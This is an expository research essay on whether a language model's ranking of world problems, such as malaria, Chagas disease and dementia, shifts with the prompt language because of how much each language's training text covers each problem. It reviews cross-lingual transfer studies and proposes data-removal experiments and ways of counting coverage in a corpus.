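# Testing Whether a Language Model's Ranking of Problems Follows What Each Language Writes About

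## What a difference between prompt languages could reveal

A large language model can answer the same question differently in different languages, even when the question calls for judgement, such as how serious the world's problems are. If a model ranks those problems differently in Spanish and in English, one possible reason is that it learned from text that gives each problem a different share of attention in the two languages. Several other things could produce the same difference, so testing this explanation takes some care.

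In a hypothetical example, someone asks a model in English to rank malaria, Chagas disease and dementia by their importance to the world. (Chagas disease is a parasitic infection that bloodsucking insects spread in Latin America, and it can damage the heart decades later.) The model ranks dementia first, then malaria, then Chagas. When the person asks the same question in Spanish in a new conversation, the model ranks dementia first, then Chagas, then malaria. The language of the question is the *prompt language*, and the order in which the model places a fixed list of problems is its *issue ranking*. Changing the prompt language has swapped two diseases in the issue ranking, but it is unclear how much anyone can conclude from the swap about the text the model learned from.

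### How one model learns many languages

A language model is a large set of numbers. Training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in its training corpus, which includes web pages, books and articles. Developers usually use the same numbers for every language in the corpus, so what the model learns from English text can turn up in its Spanish answers. This is called *cross-lingual transfer*. If it were complete, text in all languages would feed one common pool, and there would be no difference between prompt languages for the coverage explanation to explain. A multilingual model with no transfer would in effect be a separate model for each language.

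Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, call these extremes a "polyglot", which answers alike in every language, and a "multitude", which answers like a crowd of monolingual models. They gave more than thirty models human-translated survey questions in eight European languages and found neither extreme consistently. The most consistent models gave the same answer in every language on sex discrimination in hiring, but answers differed by language on whether people need a job to develop their talents. Transfer is therefore partial, and its extent depends on the question.

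Training data also contains much more text in some languages than in others. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studied an Anthropic model trained mostly on English text. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (2025) tested popular models on four teaching tasks in English and six other languages, and found that performance somewhat followed how much of each language was in the training data. A ranking in Swahili may therefore be less reliable than one in English, and it may also rely heavily on what the model learned from English.

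A model that has only had this training in prediction is a *base model*. Given a question, it continues the text, perhaps with an answer, perhaps with more questions. Developers then use example answers and people's ratings to train it to answer users in a preferred way. This produces an *instruction-tuned model*, the kind most people meet. The second stage can change a ranking even when what the corpus covers stays the same. The raters for the model that Durmus and colleagues studied were mainly North Americans working in English. A base model is closer to the corpus but harder to question. Labat and colleagues got their steadiest answers from large instruction-tuned models and much less steady ones from small base models.

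### Coverage, magnitude and local relevance

A problem's *coverage share* is the portion of one language's text on the listed problems that discusses that problem. Because the share is calculated within each language, it doesn't depend on there being more English text than Spanish overall. *Magnitude* is how much harm the problem does, for the world or for one country, measured independently of how much anyone writes about it. *Local relevance* is how much the problem matters to people in a particular place.

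The three diseases kill very different numbers of people. Dementia killed 2.1 million people in 2023, making it the fifth leading cause of death worldwide, according to *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) from the World Health Organization (WHO). Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). WHO's *Chagas disease (also known as American trypanosomiasis)* (2026) reports more than 10,000 deaths a year from Chagas and about 8 million infections.

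These figures are estimates, and *Global, regional, and national burden of Chagas disease, 1990-2023* (2025) gives more infections (10.5 million) and fewer deaths (8,420). But malaria kills at least sixty times as many people as Chagas by either estimate. The order of malaria and dementia is less certain, because most malaria deaths are of children under five and dementia mostly kills old people. Someone who counted years of life lost instead of deaths could reasonably put malaria first. So the English answer in the opening case is defensible with its top two in either order, but ranking Chagas above malaria for the world as a whole is very hard to defend.

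The Spanish answer, which ranks Chagas above malaria, is easy to defend for Latin America. About 95% of malaria deaths occur in WHO's African Region, while Chagas occurs mainly in 21 Latin American countries, 16 of them Spanish-speaking. Chagas kills more people in the region than malaria does, according to One Health Trust, a public health research organisation, and to a spokesman for the global health agency Unitaid in Global Issues' *World Chagas Day calls for primary health care to track ‘silent’ disease* (2023). So the Spanish answer is about right for a person in Bolivia, wrong for the world, and of no special use to a Spanish speaker in Madrid.

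Health agency fact sheets do not give coverage, the share of a language's text that is about a given problem. Chagas probably has a larger share of Spanish text than of English text, but this is uncertain because at most one in ten people with Chagas gets a diagnosis, according to Global Issues, and people do not write much about an illness they do not know they have. Coverage and local relevance could also differ for dementia. It is the third leading cause of death in high-income countries, but over 60% of the 57 million people living with it are in low- and middle-income countries, according to WHO's *Dementia* (2026). In a language whose speakers live mostly in poorer countries, dementia could have a small coverage share despite considerable local relevance.

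### Why switching the language resembles a natural experiment

The direct way to test whether coverage shapes rankings would be to train two models on corpora that differ only in the amount of text about Chagas, and compare their answers. This is very expensive at the scale of a commercial model, and outsiders cannot do it, so switching the prompt language serves as a cheap substitute.

Asking the same question in English and in Spanish works something like a natural experiment, in which circumstances change one factor and leave the rest alone, so that researchers can observe the effect. The model's weights are the same in both cases, and so are the facts, such as how many people Chagas disease kills. The prompt language changes which part of the corpus is most closely tied to the words of the question, since Spanish words appeared in training mostly among other Spanish words. Something similar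 happens with text that a user supplies. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) hid contradictory statements, in different languages, inside long documents and asked models about them. Several models clearly favoured the statement in the prompt language. Because this result concerns documents in the prompt, it makes a similar bias from training text plausible but does not demonstrate one.

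The substitute has two weaknesses. The first is that switching languages changes several things at once. With enough repetitions, an experimenter can be confident that the switch to Spanish caused the swap, but the switch also changed the words, the hint about where the user lives, the coverage and perhaps the thoroughness of the instruction tuning. The experiment identifies only the combined effect of these changes.

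The other weakness is that a model may still reason in English when the prompt is in another language. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) had models score the strength of state and society in five countries over time, with prompts in English and in translation. The scores barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 between the two versions' year-to-year movements. But the models often wrote their reasoning in English whatever the prompt language, and the study warns against taking the stable scores as proof that the corpus is unbiased. If a model reasons about the Spanish question in English, an unchanged ranking is weak evidence against the coverage explanation.

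### Five explanations of the swap

One possible explanation is *coverage*: Chagas takes up a larger share of writing about disease in Spanish than in English, and the model has learned to treat that share as a sign of importance, so it ranks Chagas higher when prompted in Spanish. If this is right, Chagas should still rank higher in Spanish when the prompt mentions that the user lives in Kenya, or when it includes a *scope statement*, meaning words that say for whom to judge importance, such as "for the world as a whole". Across a long list of problems, those that rank higher in Spanish should be the ones with a larger share of coverage in Spanish than in English, including problems that don't especially harm Spanish speakers. A base model should show the same pattern.

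*Location inference.* Under this explanation, the model treats Spanish as a clue that the user lives in Latin America and answers for that place. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found a similar effect in law, where the input language influenced which country's rules chatbots applied. In the opening case, this explanation also predicts that Chagas will rank higher in Spanish, so changing the language alone can't distinguish it from the previous one. Adding the user's location can. If the model is inferring location, an English question from someone in Bolivia should raise Chagas in the ranking, and a Spanish question from someone in Kenya should not. Stating the question's scope clearly should also shrink the effect. Whether the behaviour is a fault depends on the question. A user who asks simply which disease matters most may well want the local answer, but the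 person in the opening case asked about the world.

*Instruction tuning.* A model tuned mostly in English may learn to answer health questions from official death counts and carry only part of that habit over to Spanish. Its rankings would then differ between the two languages because of the tuning. If so, the gap should appear, or change a good deal, between the base model and its tuned version, and there would be no reason to expect Chagas in particular to gain. Labat and colleagues raise uneven tuning as a possible cause of their own results because their models agreed across languages on discrimination and the environment, where tuning for harmlessness would have an effect, but differed on work and family. They leave open whether incomplete transfer between languages explains the pattern instead. Tuning could also hide a difference by teaching the model one stock answer in every language.

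The ranking may differ between languages because translation has changed the question slightly. "Demencia" is the medical term, but in everyday Spanish it can also mean madness. If translation is the cause, dementia is more likely to move in the ranking than Chagas, and the movement should disappear when the wording changes to, say, "Alzheimer's disease and other dementias". *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares the political positions of five models, sensibly guards against this problem by running both an official and a machine translation of the questionnaire and separately reporting the changes of order that occur under both.

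*Random variation.* Models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and trivial changes of format can also alter their answers. If random variation fully explains the swap between malaria and Chagas, then repeating the English question or listing the diseases in another order should swap them about as often as switching to Spanish does, and in no consistent direction. Labat and colleagues ran each question through 5,760 variants, combining eight languages with every order of the five answers and some small changes of format. Even their most consistent model gave its most common answer only 59% of the time on average. Language still had an effect beyond noise. After a correction for there being 120 answer orders and only eight languages, the language predicted the answer better than the order did in all seven of the models consistent enough to analyse.

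Partial transfer, a guess about location and an awkward translation could all affect the same ranking, and it would then be useful to ask how much each contributes.

### How directly anyone has tested this

No published study appears to have measured all three of the following together: how a model ranks issues in each prompt language, what share of coverage each issue gets in that language, and how large the issue is locally. One may exist, since the relevant work is scattered over several fields. The related studies each lack at least one of these measurements.

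*Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) asked models to rate the importance of issues, which is the right kind of judgement, but only their importance in the United States. *Clash of Languages* (2026) does vary the prompt language, testing eleven models in sixteen languages on fourteen political topics. Its most divergent pair, Chinese and Portuguese, differed on public transport in the same direction in all eleven models, and on most other topics that gap narrowed or reversed. We would expect a gap to depend on the topic and recur in every model if it came from text that the models' training corpora share. But the study measured stance, and a model can favour public transport without thinking it an important problem. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) comes nearest in design, because it compares answers in each language with national opinion of Russia, votes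 at the United Nations and aid to Ukraine. However, a link with public opinion is compatible both with an effect of what each language writes about and with the model inferring the user's location from the language.

Other work shows that a model's judgement of how bad something is can vary with the prompt language. The University of Zurich reports that ChatGPT gave higher casualty figures for airstrikes when asked in the language of the attacked group. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Qwen3 underestimated the severity of depression in social media posts more often when prompted in Chinese than in English. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that, among six languages, one Gemini model's bias in assessing risks was smallest in English and largest in Chinese, but it explicitly draws no conclusion about the cause.

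There is also evidence that prompt language sometimes makes little difference. *One world, one opinion?* (Goethals, 2024) asked models in ten languages to name the most prominent people in various fields and got many of the same names each time. Isaac Newton was the mathematician named most often in every language. When Durmus and colleagues translated survey questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the answers did not move towards the opinions of people in Russia, China or Turkey, but they did move when the prompt asked how someone from a given country would respond. The study tested one 2023 model, trained mostly on English, and asked about opinions. Still, its result makes it harder to infer what the training text in a language contains from how a model answers in that language.

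## How text in one language affects answers in that language

For coverage in a language to change how a model ranks issues, several steps must occur in order. For example, Spanish training text must mention Chagas disease often enough to make the model better at recalling it when the prompt is in Spanish. What the model recalls must then enter its answer, or the reasoning it writes before the answer. Finally, the model must rank Chagas above malaria because it recalled Chagas more strongly or in more detail.

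There is good evidence from many languages that models recall a fact better when text repeats it more often, but only for facts with a right answer, such as the capital of France. There is less evidence that what a model recalls affects its judgements. Researchers have asked models which of two countries is larger, or which of two people is more popular, but apparently not which of two problems matters more. The coverage explanation therefore relies on analogy when it extends the findings on recall to judgements of importance.

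### Repetition and recall in twelve languages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed OLMo-7B through pretraining. OLMo models suit this work because the Allen Institute for AI, which develops them, publishes their training text and saved versions from during training. The researchers took 1,197 facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object (France, capital, Paris), and asked the model for each fact in twelve languages. They measured a fact's frequency in a language by counting the training documents that contained both the subject and the object as spelled in that language.

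The last version of the model studied was trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Across all languages combined, the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it. The relationship was already that strong after 30,000 of the 400,000 training steps. The model also recalled frequent facts more often within each language. In Russian, it recalled nearly every fact that appeared in more than a thousand documents.

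The correlation of 0.93 is for groups of facts with similar frequencies. Frequency is a much weaker predictor of whether the model recalls a single fact. Liu and colleagues also looked for the best frequency cut-off in each language, predicting that the model would recall every fact above it and no fact below. In Arabic this rule was right for 988 of the 1,197 facts. A rule that always predicted failure would have been right for 987, because the model recalled so few facts in Arabic. The cut-off helped most in Spanish, where it was right 59% of the time, against 53% for always guessing the more common outcome (leaving out facts that another language spells identically). If coverage affects rankings in a similar way, the effect should appear as a tendency across a long list of problems, and a single swap, like that of malaria and Chagas, would be weak evidence either way.

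The model also got some facts right in languages whose text rarely mentioned them. Liu and colleagues attribute these correct answers mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. They found that the model's internal representations of questions about rare facts were closer to those of the English versions when it answered correctly than when it didn't. Many of the correct answers concerned continents and religions. Those in languages with non-Latin alphabets also concerned musical instruments and manufacturers, while those in languages with the Latin alphabet covered a wider range of facts, including people's citizenship.

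I am not sure how many of these successes are transfer. There are only a few continents, so a model can often pick the right one from a vague association between a name and a region. The cut-off for "rare" is also high. In Arabic it was 3,485 documents, so 209 of the 210 correct answers counted as rare. To separate transfer from guesswork, and both from what the model learned in the language itself, researchers have to change the training text.

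### Removing facts from Persian

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model carries facts over from English to Persian. They started with a small model (572 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model) trained only on English text and code. They then trained copies of it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixed with some English so that the copies wouldn't lose what they had already learned. For each copy, they used a different version of the Persian text, with chosen facts removed. If a copy could still give a removed fact in Persian, it had probably carried the fact over from English.

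The 500 chosen facts form a set called SIFT (Stratified Intervention Facts for Transfer), with 386 about subjects known around the world and 114 about subjects from Iran or the wider Persian-speaking world. In the lightest removal, the researchers deleted only sentences that named both the subject and the object, such as Einstein and physics. In a stricter one, they deleted every sentence that named the subject. In another version, they replaced those sentences with ones that kept the subject's name but contained no relevant information. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of text at random while keeping every sentence that named a subject or object from the set.

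To test a copy, the researchers completed a Persian sentence with the right answer and with four wrong ones, and checked which version the model gave the highest probability. In the easy test, the wrong answers came at random from other facts of the same kind. In the hard test, they were similar to the right one. For an Iranian's birthplace, for example, they were other large Iranian cities. A model that merely associates Persian names with Iran can pass the easy test but not the hard one.

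| Persian text the model read | Share removed | Correct, hard test | Correct, easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English-only model) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| All of it | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| With those sentences replaced by bland ones | 8.09% | 28.0% | 35.2% |
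| Without random other sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |

Deleting random text did not reduce accuracy, so the drop in the other versions comes from losing the facts. Deleting sentences that contained both the subject and the object of a fact left much of the knowledge in place, probably because a document can name Einstein in one sentence and physics in the next. Deleting every mention of the subject lowered accuracy on the hard test to 32.4%, only about six points above a model that had not been trained on Persian, so the model had learned most of what it knew in Persian from Persian text.

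A little knowledge did transfer from English to Persian. On the hard test in Persian, the strictly filtered model got 39.9% of the facts it knew in English right, compared with 24.4% of those it didn't. The English-only model showed almost no such gap, so the facts known in English were not simply easier to guess.

How much transferred depended on how often English text mentioned the subject. Accuracy was barely above chance for subjects with fewer than a thousand English mentions, and 46% to 51% for those with between 100,000 and 10 million. Persian text still added a lot for subjects with one to ten million English mentions, where the model trained on all the Persian text reached 82%. Persian subjects had a median of only 284 mentions in the English text, against 196,000 for worldwide ones, and facts about them transferred much worse (25.0% against 41.5%). That comparison is shaky because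 the model answered only about two dozen of the Persian questions correctly in English.

For issue rankings, this suggests comparing languages on problems that English text hardly covers. A model's Spanish or Persian answers about such a problem must draw mostly on text in the same language. Malaria, by contrast, has so much English coverage that some of it probably affects the model's answers in every language.

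### How much transfer it takes to flatten a ranking

If a model transferred everything it learned in one language to the other, differences in coverage could not make its Spanish and English rankings differ. With no transfer, each ranking would depend only on coverage in its own language. How much a real model transfers between these extremes therefore determines whether comparing prompt languages can reveal an effect of coverage.

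Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, put a number on this. They trained bilingual models from scratch and slipped in 2,048 invented facts, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in varied wordings. They then fitted the equation

accuracy in language A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

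The ratio β_B / β_A is the number of exposures to a fact in the question's language that have the same effect as one exposure in the other language. If the ratio is 1, an exposure has the same effect in either language.

For English and Arabic in a small model, the ratio of a foreign exposure's effect to a native one's was 0.009, averaged over both directions, so it took more than a hundred foreign exposures to match a single native exposure. The ratio was 0.019 for English and Russian, and 0.059 for English and Arabic in a model of 7 billion parameters.

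Even weak transfer between languages can make a model's Spanish ranking match its English one if there is far more text in English. In a made-up example, Spanish training text has 600 documents on Chagas and 400 on malaria, while English has 1,000 and 9,000. The model ranks the two diseases in Spanish by the number of documents on each, counting an English document as a fraction of a Spanish one. With no transfer, Chagas comes first. If the fraction is 0.01, Chagas still leads by 610 to 490. At 0.025 they tie at 625 each. At 0.06, which is very little transfer by ordinary standards, malaria leads by 940 to 660, as it does in English.

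The straight-line equation is an approximation, and in the experiments by Gaber and colleagues, extra exposures brought diminishing returns. But the example still suggests which languages to test. The effect of coverage should be clearest in languages with plenty of their own text and little transfer from English, such as Chinese, Russian or Japanese. In Swahili, English text might outweigh Swahili text even if each English document has very little effect. Similar rankings in Swahili and English would therefore be poor evidence that coverage has no effect.

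Transfer between English and Spanish is probably stronger than between English and Arabic. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens, and practically no facts transferred between them. When they made the model share half of the numbers representing each pair of matching tokens, the transfer ratio rose to 0.827. English and Spanish share an alphabet and many words, including "malaria" and "Chagas". This overlap might help much of what the model learns from English text transfer to Spanish, though the experiment did not include a pair of natural languages with the same alphabet.

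Some knowledge that seems not to transfer between languages may be in the model even though a question in one language fails to retrieve it. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that having models explore a question through other languages raised a measure of knowledge transfer by up to 21%, without changing the models or giving them outside sources. A model that reasons at length before answering could do some of this by itself, and so rank problems more similarly across languages than a model that answers immediately.

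### From recall to judgement

Even if a model recalls Chagas disease more readily in Spanish, it might still rank the diseases by death toll rather than by how readily it recalls them. The closest evidence on this comes from questions about size.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but France appears about three times as often in the training text they used. They found that early in training, a model picks whichever country appears more often in that text. Later it tends to pick whichever comes first in the question, or whichever comes last. If it gets far enough in training, it begins to choose by area.

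The researchers showed that frequency caused the early stage by changing the training text of small models so that all countries appeared about equally often, which made the preference for frequent countries much weaker. They acknowledge that selecting different text also changes its subject matter, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of frequency. They saw the same stages in the larger OLMo-2 models, whose training text they did not alter. The versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas, while those with 13 billion and 32 billion did.

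So models seem to fall back on frequency until they learn something better. Even late in training, though, the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequent one.

Popularity still affects fully trained models' answers to some degree. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer or which of two cities has more people, and separately asked for the numbers. The models' choices often contradicted the numbers they gave, even though following those numbers would have produced more right answers. With other cues balanced, models were roughly 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger thing was also the more popular, as measured by page views. The order of the two names usually affected the answers more than their popularity did. Larger models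 made better use of their numbers, and writing out the reasoning first helped models of every size.

By analogy with ranking rivers by length, coverage should affect an issue ranking most when a small model answers immediately, and least when a large one first writes down how many people each disease kills. The analogy is loose because a model that knows the rivers' lengths can rank them without relying on how often each is mentioned, whereas importance has no agreed formula. Even a model that knows every death toll must decide how to weigh deaths against disability, or present harm against future risk, and how often each issue is mentioned could influence that decision.

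Popularity judgements are at the other extreme, because how often something is mentioned is nearly the right answer. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens of pretraining data for two OLMo models, then had the models judge which were more popular. The larger model's rankings from paired comparisons correlated with the counts at 0.795 on average.

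This is the closest anyone has come to tying a model's judgements to counts in its own training text, but it overstates what we should expect for world problems. The researchers chose the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned items of each type, and very famous people are easy to tell from very obscure ones. The correlation was 0.51 among the most mentioned items alone and 0.31 among the least mentioned. A list of major world problems is more like the most mentioned group. Mentions are also a reasonable basis for judging popularity, which is largely a matter of people talking about something, but not for judging importance. This is only a guess, but I expect frequency to affect judged importance more than judged size and less than judged popularity.

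There is some evidence that models can distinguish what is important from what is common. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had 13 models summarise documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The shortest summaries presumably contain what a model treats as most important. In summaries of medical trials, the models best preserved the focus of the study. Only 26% of the trial reports mentioned side effects, but the models consistently kept some of that information when it was there. The researchers conclude that frequency alone does not predict what models keep.

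I don't think this counts for much against the coverage explanation. "Frequency" here means the share of trial reports that mention side effects, and the researchers did not measure frequency in the models' training text. They also scored each topic only on the documents that contained it, so a rare topic could still score well if the models included it whenever it came up. Training frequency matters most when a model has to work from memory, as it does when ranking the world's problems, but a model writing a summary is given the material. The finding is still relevant because a model can use signs of importance other than frequency. A trial report makes clear what the trial is about, and training text similarly includes explicit statements about which diseases kill the most people.

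When the researchers in the same study asked models directly how important each topic was, the ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with what the models kept in their summaries (0.56 at best). An issue ranking is also a direct rating, so it may not match what the same model would emphasise in, say, an overview of global health.

### The language a model reasons in

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they don't always do so in the language of the question. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the question language and the reasoning language separately. They gave models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and told them to reason in one of the two languages, for four combinations in all. Of the dilemmas, 847 came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 were adapted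 from a Chinese collection. Nine models completed all four combinations.

Changing the language of the reasoning moved the share of guilty verdicts by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with about 3.5 for changing the language of the dilemma. Li and colleagues therefore call the reasoning language the dominant factor.

The input language appears to matter more in their counts of individual verdicts than in their averages. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language flipped between 0.82 and 1.15 times as many verdicts as changing the input language, depending on the model. On the Chinese dilemmas, the range was 0.56 to 1.08, so the input language mattered more for several models. Both results can be true if the reasoning language shifts verdicts mostly in one direction while the input language shifts them in both, so that the input language's effects cancel in the average.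 An issue ranking can also change through many small swaps that cancel out, so a small average effect doesn't show that the language of the question hardly matters.

The models' priorities changed less than their verdicts. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority predicted each model's verdicts. The order of these considerations stayed much the same across the four combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The models mostly became more lenient or stricter overall. If the same happens with world problems, a model might call all of them less serious in Chinese and still rank them in the same order. But this may not hold for diseases, because ranking them depends more on what the model recalls about each one than ranking a few broad moral considerations does.

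Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to. For a model that always reasons in English, asking a question in Spanish changes only the input. The model probably draws mainly on what it learned from English text, so its Spanish ranking will resemble its English one even if Spanish coverage has strongly affected other parts of the model. The ranking still correctly describes what Spanish-speaking users get.

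Anyone testing the coverage explanation should therefore record the language of the reasoning along with the answer. If a model follows instructions about which language to reason in, the experimenter can test all four combinations of English and Spanish for the question and the reasoning. If coverage matters mainly through what the model recalls while it reasons, an English question with Spanish reasoning should raise Chagas in the ranking, and a Spanish question with English reasoning should not. Models don't always follow such instructions. When told to reason in English about a Chinese dilemma, models complied anywhere from 0% to 97% of the time. Testing a base model, or a model with its reasoning switched off, is also useful because the answer then has to come straight from the prompt. Even then, the visible text shows only the language in which a model writes, and the computation behind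 it may not belong to any one language.

### A removal test for coverage

An experimenter can adapt the SIFT experiment to test directly whether coverage changes a ranking. They would remove or add text about one problem in one language, such as Chagas disease in Spanish, and then measure where the model ranks the problem instead of whether it knows a fact.

1. Start from a base model that has read only English. It should be larger than the one Oji and colleagues used, because a model with 572 million parameters may choose between two diseases by their position in the question. The results on country size suggest at least 13 billion parameters, which makes the experiment expensive.

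2. Choose several problems besides Chagas, some with a lot of English coverage and some with little. Avoid any that are so common that removing them would damage the Spanish text as a whole. Oji and colleagues left out subjects such as Iran and Microsoft for this reason, and climate change might cause the same trouble.

3. List all the names of each problem in Spanish. For Chagas these include "mal de Chagas", "tripanosomiasis americana", the name of the parasite, and local words for the insect that carries it, such as "vinchuca".

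4. Prepare several versions of the Spanish text: one complete, one with half of the documents on Chagas removed, one with all of them removed, and one with the number doubled. Whole documents are safer than sentences, given how much leaked through in the Persian experiment. The extra documents should be new ones, since repeated text can make a model worse. As controls, remove the same amount of text at random in one version, and the same amount of text about other diseases in another.

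5. Train a copy of the model on each version with identical settings, and repeat the training a few times with different random starting conditions to see how much the rankings vary by chance.

6. Ask every copy, in Spanish and in English, to compare Chagas with each other problem on the list for the world as a whole, with the names in both orders.

The effect specific to Spanish is the change in Chagas's rank in Spanish, compared with the control, minus the same change in English. If removing the Spanish documents lowers Chagas by four places in Spanish and one in English, that effect is three places, and the one-place drop in English is a sign of transfer. If Chagas falls equally far in both languages, coverage affects the ranking, but transfer has spread the effect to English. A test that only switched the prompt language would have missed this effect.

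Every copy gets the same Spanish question, so the hint about the user's location stays constant, unlike when the prompt language is switched. A difference between copies therefore has to come from the training text. Location inference could still affect the answers, because a copy trained without Spanish text about Chagas may infer that the user lives in Latin America but not connect the disease with the region. Stating the scope of the question helps, as it does in the simpler test.

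A harder problem is that removing text about Chagas also removes facts about the disease, including how many people it kills, what it does to the heart and how few patients get treatment. A copy trained without any of this text may rank Chagas low because it lacks basic information about the disease. Its ranking would then be little evidence of whether models treat the amount written about a problem as a measure of its importance. The versions with half or double the coverage are therefore more informative than the version with none. The experimenter should also check that each copy can still describe the disease and give a rough death toll.

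The added documents could also test whether the model responds to how much is written about a disease or to what the text says about it. One set could cover the life of Carlos Chagas, the classification of the insects and the history of the parasite's discovery, without saying how much harm the disease does. Another set of the same size could describe the harm. If the first set raises the disease's rank as much as the second, the model is responding to mere mentions. If only the second set raises it, the model is responding to what the text says, which is a more reasonable way to form a judgement. The first set might have no effect or even lower the rank. In the Persian experiment, adding bland sentences about a subject gave worse results on the main test than adding none, but slightly better results when the researchers used a question-and-answer format.

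Adding text also takes much less training than removing it. Removing coverage means repeating all the Spanish training, whereas new documents can be added in a short extra round of training on an existing open model. But text used at the end of training may affect a model more than the same text spread throughout. A comparison copy should therefore be trained on the same number of new Spanish documents about a different disease. The test is whether each copy ranks the disease in its new documents higher than before.

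## Measuring coverage in each language and the size of each problem

An experimenter who edits the training text knows how much coverage each problem has, but anyone studying an existing model has to estimate it separately for each language. They also need to know how much harm each problem does, because a model's ranking of dementia above Chagas disease may reflect death tolls rather than coverage.

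### Coverage share

The coverage share of problem p in language l is

coverage share (p, l) = mentions of p in l ÷ mentions of all listed problems in l

Here is an invented corpus in two languages. For simplicity, each document discusses at most one of the three diseases and names it once, so the number of documents about a disease equals the number of mentions of it.

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
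| All documents | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| On dementia | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| On malaria | 9,000 | 400 |
| On Chagas | 1,000 | 600 |
| On any of the three | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Coverage share of Chagas | 2.5% | 30% |

Chagas takes up 30% of the Spanish text on the three diseases and 2.5% of the English text on them. The coverage explanation therefore predicts that Chagas will rank higher in Spanish, even though Spanish makes up only 9% of this corpus and there are more English documents on Chagas than Spanish ones. If the developer doubled the Spanish text by collecting more of the same kind, Spanish would rise to 17% of the corpus, but the coverage share of Chagas in Spanish would still be 30%. A language's share of the corpus doesn't predict which disease should move up in the ranking, though it matters for other reasons, such as how far English text outweighs text in that language through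 transfer.

Dividing by the amount of text about the listed problems, rather than by all the text in the language, also removes a difference that shouldn't affect a ranking. The three diseases take up 0.4% of the English documents and 0.2% of the Spanish ones, perhaps because the Spanish text includes more about sport. This difference affects all three diseases equally, so it doesn't change their order.

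One drawback is that a problem's share depends on what else is on the list. Adding climate change would lower the share of every disease, probably by different amounts in the two languages. The ratio between two problems, such as 600 to 400 for Chagas and malaria in Spanish, would stay the same. A researcher should still fix the list before counting and use the same list in the ranking question.

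### Counting in an open corpus

When developers publish a model's training text, researchers can search it directly. Mozafari and colleagues did this for the OLMo models with infini-gram, a tool that indexes a corpus and then counts any word or phrase in it. Indexing the text took 16 machines seven days. Once the index exists, counting is easy, and the main difficulty is deciding what to count.

The first decision is which names to count for each problem. Spanish speakers call malaria both "malaria" and "paludismo", and they spell Iraq both "Irak" and "Iraq". A list of names that is less complete in Spanish than in English will distort the Spanish shares, because a problem with several common names loses more mentions than a problem with one. Wikidata, a public database that includes alternative names, is a good place to start, and native speakers can add what it lacks.

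Some names are ambiguous. The alternative names that Mozafari and colleagues took from Wikidata included "us" for the United States, so they had GPT-4.1 discard any name that could commonly refer to something else. Discarding isn't always possible. "Chagas" is also a surname and the Portuguese word for wounds, and a case-insensitive search for "AIDS" also finds pages on hearing aids. For names like these, a researcher can read a random sample of matches and multiply the total count by the share that are about the disease. If 70% of the sampled Portuguese matches for "Chagas" are about the disease, then an estimated 7,000 of 10,000 matches are.

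Hundreds of websites may carry the same news agency story, but developers usually delete most duplicates before training. They also sometimes repeat text that they consider especially good. The count should therefore use the final training mixture, including repeats, because that is the text the model was trained on.

A Spanish page that was machine-translated from English belongs in the Spanish count because the model was trained on it in Spanish, but it reflects what English speakers chose to write about. If a corpus is full of such pages, coverage shares will be similar in both languages, leaving little difference in coverage that could explain a difference in the model's rankings. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about what Spanish speakers write about should make a second count without the translations.

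Finally, counting mentions and counting documents can give different coverage shares. If a textbook uses the word "malaria" 2,000 times and a travel page uses it once, counting mentions gives the textbook 2,000 times the weight, while counting documents weights them equally. The study of factual recall in twelve languages counted documents and Mozafari and colleagues counted mentions, and both found that their counts were strongly related to what models produced. Nobody seems to have tested which count better predicts judgements of importance, so it makes sense to compute both and check whether the coverage shares agree. Where they don't, a classifier that picks out documents mainly about one of the problems would help, because it would exclude pages that only list a disease among many others.

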